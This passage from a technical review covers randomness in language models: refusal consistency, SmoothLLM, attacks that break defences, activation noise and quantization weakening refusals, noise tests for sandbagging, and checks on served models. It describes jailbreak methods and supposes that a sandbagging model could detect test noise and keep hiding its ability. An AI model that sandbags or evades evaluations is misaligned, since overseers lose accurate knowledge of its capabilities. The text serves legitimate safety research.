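Raising the temperature made refusals less consistent, but it didn't make harmful answers more common on average. Full compliance was rarest at T = 1, where it made up 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperature may be too incoherent to help anyone, so this is not good evidence that randomness makes a model safer.

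The inconsistency makes a single test of each request less reliable. At T = 1, one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of its five replies 90.3% of the time, and a majority of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the five replies include the ones being tested. A majority label also hides rare failures, since a request that gets one harmful answer in 20 still counts as refused. Larsen tested small models, and larger ones may be either more or less consistent.

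### Asking again

Rare failures matter because a user can ask many times. If each reply independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same calculation as for repeated attacks on a random classifier. If p = 0.1%, this chance is about 10% after 100 samples and 63% after 1,000. A model that looks safe when tested on one reply per request may therefore fail regularly when many people use it.

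Larsen estimated that a harmful answer would take a median of two tries for the 454 combinations of model and request that had produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies. These are only 13% of all the combinations, and they include any requests that a model answered every time, where randomness made no difference. The estimate leaves out requests with no harmful answers in 20 replies, some of which may also be risky. A request with a 5% chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 36% chance of producing none in 20 tries.

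Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical. At temperature zero, repeating a question would produce the same answer if the rest of the system were also deterministic. But a user might still get a different answer by rewording the question, and if the answer to a question is harmful, everyone who asks that question would get it.

### Voting over altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. One well-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters, often meaningless, that has this effect when added to the end of the request. Robey, Wong and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that these suffixes are fragile. Some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters reduced its success rate to below 1%.

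Their defence, SmoothLLM, adapts randomized smoothing to text:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Use a separate judge to decide whether each reply is harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority, chosen at random.

Taking a vote across altered copies of the prompt differs from simply adding noise, because a single copy may still carry a working attack but most copies probably don't. The defence needs no retraining and works with any model, though ten copies need roughly ten times the computation. It also makes the model slightly worse at ordinary tasks, because the random changes damage harmless prompts too.

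SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability of stopping an attack, but the formula assumes that the attack's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy. On average, ten of the changes land in the suffix, and at least eight do so in 86% of copies. If k = 8, each copy has an 86% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote over ten copies would let the attack through less than once in 1,000 prompts.

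SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the smoothing theorem for images, which holds for any classifier and any change within the certified radius. SmoothLLM's formula holds only for attacks with a particular weakness, and an attacker may choose an attack without it.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion weights and found that it rarely holds. The attack's success rate fell gradually as more characters of a suffix changed, and it didn't reach zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, their fitted curves level off at 1.3% for scattered changes and 4.3% for changes to a continuous block.

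Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a milder one, in which at most a share ε of the copies with k or more changes still carry a working attack. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, each copy of the 240-character prompt has at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack. But ε has to come from tests with known attacks, and it may be higher for a new one. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Their formula can predict how SmoothLLM will perform against familiar attacks, but it doesn't guarantee protection against unfamiliar ones.

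The assumption is least plausible for jailbreaks written in ordinary language, because many language models, like human readers, can usually understand a sentence with a tenth of its letters wrong. PAIR, for example, produces such jailbreaks by using a second language model to write and refine a prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that changing characters gives only moderate protection against PAIR, and instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

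### What stronger attacks found

Experience with image defences suggests that a defence should be tested against attacks designed to break it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language model defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced them had mostly reported success rates near zero. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that had held a standard set of attacks to success rates as low as 1%.

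None of the 12 defences used smoothing, so these results don't measure how well SmoothLLM works. But they do show that a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness when the attacks were not designed for the defence. They also show which attacks a smoothing defence should be tested against. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. On a selected group of tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

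Adaptive tests of smoothing defences have been narrower. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resists an adaptive version of GCG, but GCG produces the fragile suffixes that the defence was built to break. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests its newer defence with an adaptive version of PAIR, on the grounds that only black-box attacks can adapt to a defence without usable gradients. But evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and human attackers don't need gradients either, so the same reasoning would allow much stronger tests. It is still uncertain how much protection prompt smoothing gives against a determined attacker.

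### Noise in the activations weakens refusals

Adding noise inside a language model can undo some of its safety training, as Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz reported in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025). Liu, Wu and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026). They added Gaussian noise to the model's activations and gave it harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The noise's standard deviation was a fixed fraction of the activations' own.

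The table gives their results as percentages. Two classifiers judged whether the replies were harmful. A third measure counts every reply that doesn't open with a standard refusal phrase. The last column shows the average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

| Disturbance | Harmful (HarmBench classifier) | Harmful (Llama Guard 3) | No refusal phrase | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 67.8 |
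| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 60.6 |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7 | 37.3 | 31.5 | 56.9 |
| Strongest activation noise tested | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 | 51.8 |
| Strongest weight noise tested | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 59.9 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |

At 8% noise, harmful answers roughly doubled on all three measures, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about a tenth. Lost capability alone doesn't explain the increase in harmful answers, because a less capable model should also be less able to give harmful help.

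At the strongest noise, Llama Guard 3 labeled 63% of the replies harmful, but the HarmBench classifier labeled only 23% harmful, slightly fewer than at 10% noise. The model was clearly refusing less often, but some of its replies were probably too garbled to be useful. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful would include those garbled replies.

The last row matters most in practice because companies often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Rounding everything to 4 bits did about as much damage as 10% noise. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* examines the safety of other shortcuts that make activations slightly wrong. A developer who tests only the original model may therefore miss a weakness in the compressed version that customers use.

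### Why noise can protect a classifier and damage a refusal

One difference is that the image classifiers used in smoothing have usually been trained on noisy images or have a denoiser in front of them, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no such preparation for noise in its activations.

Smoothing also takes a vote over many noisy runs, while Liu and colleagues measured replies from a model that was noisy throughout. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, use a method closer to smoothing. They add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and combine the results of several noisy copies each time the model chooses an output token. This improved robustness to jailbreaks, so noise inside a language model isn't always harmful, and its effect depends on whether it is averaged out.

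Averaging over noise draws can help only if the model still refuses in most of them, and refusals may be unusually easy to disrupt. A language model first learns to continue almost any text, and safety training then makes relatively small changes to its weights so that it refuses certain requests. If noise disrupts those changes, the model may go back to answering those requests. An image classifier has no comparable earlier behavior that is dangerous in itself.

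*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal often depends on one dominant direction in the activations, with no backup, so suppressing that direction is often enough to remove the refusal. This explains why targeted changes work so well. Gu, Huang and colleagues likewise found that minor internal disturbances can produce unsafe replies, in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*.

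This explanation accounts less well for the damage from random noise. When noise of equal strength is added to each of a layer's 4,096 activations, on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length lies along any one direction. Liu and colleagues suggest that a sharp boundary between refusing and answering also contributes, because even a small disturbance can push the model across it. Noise may also build up as it passes through later layers. None of these studies separates the possible causes.

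If refusals are fragile because models never encountered noise in training, adding it there should help. Liu and colleagues tried this in two stages. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 more steps of ordinary safety training, which lowered the share of answers classified as harmful by the HarmBench classifier from 10.7% to 6.7% when no noise was added. But 10% activation noise still raised the figure to 21.1%, so the extra training did little to make the model less fragile.

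In the second stage, they repeatedly chose a random direction v in the space of weights θ, measured the safety error f a small distance β along it in both directions, and adjusted the weights using

[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v.

On average, these steps reduce the error of a model with noisy weights, so they favour weights that can change slightly without stopping the model from refusing. With 10% activation noise, the share of harmful answers fell from 21.1% to 19.9% by the HarmBench classifier, and from 26.0% to 23.7% by Llama Guard 3. The second stage added only 13% to the training time. In a separate comparison, ten steps of this kind worked better than ten more steps of ordinary safety training, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain is still small, and most of the damage from noise remains.

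*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) tries to make a model's refusals survive the loss of individual neurons. During training, it switches off the neurons that contribute most to refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse using the others. It also applies random dropout, which spreads refusal over many neurons too. When an attacker removed the most important refusal neurons from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way, other neurons took over, and this happened again after a second round of removals. Because the training combines dropout with switching off chosen neurons, which isn't random, this result doesn't show how much the dropout contributes.

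### Using noise to look for hidden ability

Testers can also make use of the fragility of trained behaviour. Companies and governments test models for dangerous skills, and a model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, could pass as harmless. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for sandbagging in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*.

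Tice and colleagues prompted or trained models to underperform, or "sandbag", then added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured the scores again at several noise levels. Noise usually lowers an ordinary model's score, but they found that it can raise a sandbagging model's score considerably, probably because a moderate amount of noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the model's ability.

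The method requires access to the weights, but the tester doesn't need to know how the model is hiding its ability. Its main measure is the improvement ratio, which is the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. An honest model's ratio can also exceed 1 by luck, because the tester keeps only the best result. A model that guesses among four answers to each of 100 questions scores 25 on average, but the best of ten such runs averages about 32, a ratio of nearly 1.3. Testers therefore need to compare the ratio with that of honest models on the same questions.

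A later trial was less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied the test to models that other researchers had built to underperform. It modified the original method by using low-rank noise, which changes the weights only in a limited set of patterns. Some scores rose, with improvement ratios of up to 1.25 for one model on two sets of difficult questions. But the method was unreliable, and it couldn't distinguish sandbagging from underperformance with a harmless cause, such as an unsuitable prompt. It also needed many runs at different noise levels and seeds, which takes a lot of compute when each task is long.

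A rising score is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, but a falling score doesn't show that the model was performing as well as it could. Moreover, the models in these experiments underperformed because researchers had made them do so. Underperformance that arose during ordinary training might be more deeply embedded in the weights and harder to remove with noise.

A model might even detect the noise in a sandbagging test. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed models' activations while they processed a sentence, then asked them about the disturbance. Control questions showed that the noise wasn't simply making models answer "yes" to everything. Olmo3.1-32B rarely reported a disturbance but could locate it accurately, so models may detect more than they report. In principle, a sandbagging model could keep its score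 low whenever it detected noise. The experiment didn't test for that, and it disturbed activations, whereas the sandbagging test disturbs weights.

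## What does randomness cost in reproducibility and testing?

A tester who runs the same evaluation twice may get different scores for three reasons. The developer may have retrained the network from a different seed, which changes its starting weights and the order of its training examples. The system may add noise at run time or, like a language model, sample its output at random. Or there may be accidental nondeterminism, where the computer adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds them differently.

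Recording the seed makes run-time noise repeatable if the arithmetic stays the same, but it does not remove accidental nondeterminism. For training, it only partly solves the problem and must be done carefully. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets seeds for Python, two numerical libraries and the GPU. It can also request deterministic operations, with a warning that this may slow training and may not cover every operation.

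Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how closely reusing a training seed reproduces a model. They pretrained a billion-weight language model twice more from the same seed, data and starting weights. After giving every model the same safety training, they recorded how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Copies of a single pretrained model had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.985 across prompts. The correlation was 0.814 between models pretrained from different seeds and only 0.844 between those pretrained from the same seed, probably because tiny rounding differences grew during training. An engineer who wants to reproduce a model's behaviour therefore has to keep its weights.

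### Results that change with the training seed

Research in reinforcement learning made this problem well known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups and averaged each group of five. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the difference was statistically significant.

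Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits will show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. One such split therefore doesn't show how often comparisons of this kind find a false difference. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

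The same thing still happens with language models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek three times, each with a different seed. The scores on their 1,000-question test were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The usual error bar for that test is ±3.4 points, but it covers only the variation due to the choice of questions. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every improvement they had credited to better data or training recipes.

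They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both figures assume a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. That estimate comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model with the low score often left out the requested answer line, so part of the gap may reflect formatting more than reasoning.

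A conventional significance test doesn't protect against this error. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model trained from one seed seemed to make steadily fewer errors as its training set grew. One of those improvements was statistically significant, but the test accounted only for the choice of questions, not the choice of seed. With three new seeds, the average error was practically the same at all four training set sizes.

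Other evidence suggests that language models vary less than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' results, because models with similar average scores can still fail on different inputs. But averages can also mislead when the differences of interest are small. Chang and colleagues compared the average jailbreak rates of models trained on two sets of pretraining data. Using one model per set gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of six models per set.

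Run-time randomness adds variation even when the model is fixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each, and accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition varied by up to 15%. One extra correct answer on that test raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the seed has no effect. The answer can still vary because computers round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order in which numbers are added. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 twice leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

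The order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can add up a whole sum alone. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial results. That groups the numbers differently and can change the last digits. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other people are using the server.

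A change in the last digits affects which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost the same score. *MarginGate* (2026) found that these token changes are rare and can usually be detected by looking for near-ties. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer. Changing the number or type of GPUs had similar effects.

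Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect with a Qwen3 model of 235 billion weights. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

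The team fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. After the team improved one of the kernels, the deterministic version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

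### Deterministic inference in 2026

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that these modes work better for some models than for others. They computed the same token scores under different conditions and checked whether every bit matched. They varied the batch, split the prompt into chunks, reused stored results from earlier requests, and compared scores computed while the model generated text with scores computed when the same text was read back in. The table gives the number of matches for Gemma3-4B. FA3 and Triton are alternative kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones.

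| Software | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in chunks (of 90) | Written or read back (of 384) | Stored results reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
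| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every comparison. The test is strict because scores can differ in their last bits without changing any word of the reply.

Vosti, Qin and colleagues' own system produced matching output in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Computer-checked proofs cover both its scheduling and the selected GPU kernels, under stated assumptions such as a correct compiler. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' ordinary modes. The proofs show that the answer doesn't change with server load, but they don't show that it is right, and a deterministic server can repeat the same mistake every time.

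Speed is still the main obstacle to deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when a single request in a batch needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. It suggests this slowdown is why operators mostly kept deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

Newer designs try to avoid that slowdown on every token. *MarginGate* runs the fast kernels and repeats a step deterministically only when the top tokens are close. It repeated about 19% of steps on Llama 3.1 8B. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to a repeatable size, so most of the fast kernels add in the same order each time.

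None of this guarantees identical results on different hardware. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of GPU matched exactly. On a different type of GPU, the scores differed by about one part in ten million.

### How many trials a random system needs

One run of a random system shows only what happened that time. If its failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, the system would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

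If a randomized system passes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Reducing that limit to one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit from about 0.3% to 0.47%.

How the tester spreads the runs across prompts matters too. Suppose a language model gives no harmful replies in 1,000 runs, with 20 runs on each of 50 prompts. The harmful rate for any one of those prompts could still be as high as 14%. Because the test covers only 50 prompts, up to 6% of all prompts could always get a harmful reply. More runs on the same prompts would lower the 14% limit but not the 6% limit. Both limits matter because refusals can be unstable, as Larsen found.

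Comparing two systems takes even more trials. Let their true accuracies be p₁ and p₂. The number of independent trials needed for each system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Trials per system |
|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
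| 90% and 92% | 3,200 |
| 90% and 91% | 13,500 |

With 1,000 trials per system, a tester would detect the difference between 90% and 91% only about 12% of the time.

Testing both systems on the same inputs can reduce these numbers, because inputs that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. If d is the share of inputs on which exactly one system is right, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.01²)/0.01² inputs. For two similar deterministic systems, d might be 3%, and the test would take about 2,300 inputs. If run-time noise raised d to 10%, the test would take about 7,800, even if both average accuracies stayed the same.

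Adding test questions can't remove variation between training seeds. If scores vary between seeds by the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated, detecting a one-point difference between two training recipes with 80% power takes about 300 training runs of each. Few developers could afford that. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, because they are comparing two specific sets of weights rather than the recipes that produced them.

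### Why noisy defences cost more to attack

Testing a defence under attack multiplies these costs. With noise in the system, each gradient is the average gradient plus a random part that changes with every draw. Suppose the random part is five times as long as the average gradient and at right angles to it. Averaging k draws divides the random part's length by √k, so the share of each step that goes in the useful direction is

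1/√(1 + 25/k).

That is 20% with one draw, 53% with ten and 89% with a hundred. With too few draws, the attack searches badly and the defence looks stronger than it is, as DiffPure did in the one-draw attacks.

Spreading the draws over many small steps, as Gao and colleagues did, still takes many gradient computations. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, attacking 10,000 images takes 40 million gradient computations, compared with two million for the same attack on a deterministic model of the same size. A tester can check that there are enough draws by increasing the number until the measured accuracy stops falling.

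Deciding whether an attack worked also takes repeated runs. Suppose a tester tries 50 altered versions of an image, each of which fools the system 10% of the time. If the tester runs each version once, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds, but a fresh run of that version will succeed only 10% of the time. If the attacker gets one try, the tester should choose the best version with one set of noise draws and score it with another. Chang and colleagues did the equivalent for jailbreaks, choosing each model's most effective prompts from half of its replies and measuring their success on the other half.

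Holding the noise constant, as Lucas and colleagues did, avoids much of the difficulty that randomness adds to reproducibility and testing, but a company that deploys the random version still has to test that version.

### How an outsider can check which model is running

People who pay for a language model over the internet usually can't see what is running on the server. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization). Bugs can also degrade the service by accident. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that one had done so for weeks by preventing the most likely tokens from being chosen.

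Running the advertised model on the same prompt and comparing its reply with the provider's can make an honest provider look dishonest, because a model's output can vary between runs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input gave different tokens.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, solve much of this problem by having the provider and the checker share a seed. Many serving programs choose a token by drawing a random number gᵢ for every possible token i and picking the token with the largest value of

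zᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where zᵢ is the model's raw score and T is the temperature. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the usual temperature probabilities. The seed fixes all the gᵢ, so only rounding can make an honest provider's choice differ from the checker's.

The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which takes less compute than generating the reply again. At each position, the checker subtracts the total for the provider's token from the largest total. If the largest total is 7.20 and the provider's token has 7.19, the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 2 would be suspicious. With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens match exactly.

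Averaging the gaps over many tokens reveals smaller changes. The table shows how often a batch of tokens from a wrongly configured Qwen3-30B-A3B looks more suspicious than a batch from an honest provider. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The honest providers use several hardware set-ups.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
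|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 52.8% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 92.2% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 62.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.9% |

Without the seed, a checker can measure only how probable the reply is under the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its average score matched the advertised model's. The adjustment didn't defeat the shared-seed check, because the provider must also produce the particular tokens the seed determines.

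A provider who cheats on only some replies is harder to catch. If a checker examines 300 randomly chosen replies and finds nothing wrong, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all replies are bad, by the same rule as for failures. This calculation assumes that each reply is long enough to judge separately. Checking only at temperature zero needs no shared seed, but a provider could then run the correct model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

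Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero check on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Replies from the other three differed more, but two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference but doesn't prove that the provider is cheating.

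### The tolerance left for cheating

The checker has to allow for the rounding differences that honest providers produce, so a dishonest provider can go undetected if its changes have no larger effect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one legitimate software package differed from the reference about as much as quantizing the attention memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main comparison because accepting it would have meant accepting the quantization too. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, even the small temperature change became detectable within a few thousand tokens.

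Greater numerical precision also lets the checker allow less rounding error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested whether an attacker could alter a model's activations without exceeding the permitted error. This was possible with the 16-bit format that many providers use, although finding the alteration fast enough to answer a live request would be difficult. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were far smaller than any alteration that worked. With fully deterministic software on identical hardware, the checker can require an exact match.

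Repeating a check doesn't make up for a loose threshold. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a checker reran a multi-step AI task several times and accepted a claimed result if it was similar enough to the reruns. When an attacker aimed for the threshold, the checker caught the attacker in only 3 of 15 trials. Extra reruns didn't help, because they only measure the similarity more precisely, and a false claim that is similar enough still passes.

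Many providers offer no shared seed. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for a substitute model using only the text of the replies and the advertised model's weights. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, which accounts for most honest differences in settings. Then it counts the replies that are still very surprising under the advertised model, since a substitute tends to produce more of them.

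*API-TAIL* raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of replies, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. Two earlier methods, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected the main substitutes at that rate. But *API-TAIL* never detected one substitute when it produced 10% of the replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it produced a quarter of them. That substitute was an earlier release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform.

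All these checks fail if the weights are secret, as they are for most leading commercial models. A provider can instead give a cryptographic proof that it ran the model it committed to, without revealing the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one reply from a 70-billion-weight model took about 13.9 hours to compute and prove, and 46 seconds to check. The system proved only 5 of the computation's 163 parts, chosen at random. It would have about a 97% chance of catching a provider who faked half the parts, but only a 3% chance if the provider faked a single part.

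*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also proves a random sample of the computation, but lets the provider run its ordinary software and allows for rounding at each sampled step. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole reply, affects far more than half. Lowering the share that can go undetected to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work for each proof by about 6.6.

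Song's system has another gap because the provider contributes part of the seed. The provider could honestly generate several replies and send whichever it prefers. Each would pass the check, and Song explicitly says the guarantee doesn't cover this kind of manipulation.

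## Can a system that stays random be formally verified?

Test runs can show that a random system's failure rate is below some limit, but only at some level of confidence. A formal proof removes that doubt. For a system without noise, the verifier has to prove that no permitted input leads to a bad output. But noise may cause almost every input to occasionally lead to one, so the verifier has to prove a limit on how often this happens.

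### From finding one failure to measuring a probability

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two weights w₁ and w₂, and the output ReLU(w₂ × ReLU(w₁x)). ReLU, a standard step in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose an output above 1 is bad. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.4, the output is 0.8x, so no permitted input produces a bad output.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU can be on or off. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and standard methods quickly settle the question. But 300 ReLUs have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. It handled networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, including a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.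 In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). The problem is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed bad input is quick, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

In an example from *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024), the system draws both weights from a standard Gaussian distribution. The output is bad when both weights are positive and w₁w₂x is above 1. At x = 1, the worst input, this happens 5.2% of the time. Calculating that figure takes an integral over all pairs of weights, and for a network with 100,000 random weights the integral has 100,000 dimensions. Batten and colleagues point out that even deciding whether one setting of the weights belongs in the safe region is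 NP-complete.

If the noise can take only a finite number of values, the integral becomes a count. Suppose dropout switches each of 20 units on or off by coin toss. The network then has about a million equally likely versions, and the chance of a bad output is the share of versions that produce one. Counting the versions that do is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, because anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero.

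Verification also requires choosing which probability to bound. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) bounds the chance that a single draw of the weights is safe for every permitted input. Another option is to bound the lowest chance of a safe answer at any single input. In the earlier coin toss between two classifiers, no single change fools both, but each has some change that fools it. The chance that the chosen classifier is safe for every input is therefore zero, while the chance of a right answer at any one input is at least 50%. The first measure is stricter and suits a system that draws its weights once and keeps them, because an attacker can then search for an input that fools that draw.

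### Adding up boxes of safe weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, usually a Gaussian that training has fitted. Wicker and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the chance that such a network is safe:

1. Draw a set of weights and build a box around it by letting each weight vary within an interval.
2. Pass the box and the whole set of permitted inputs through the network together, keeping a lower and an upper limit on every value.
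3. If all the possible outputs are safe, add the probability of the box to a running total.
4. Repeat with other boxes that don't overlap.

In the two-weight network, the output can't exceed 1 when both weights are between −1 and 1, and this box holds 46.6% of the probability. In a second box, with w₁ from −3 to −1 and w₂ from −3 to 3, the output is always zero, which adds 15.7%. Together, the two boxes prove that the network is safe at least 62% of the time, although the true figure is 94.8%.

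The limits on each value can also be loose. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x) − x for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Wicker and colleagues also use sloping lines as limits, which are tighter but take more computation.

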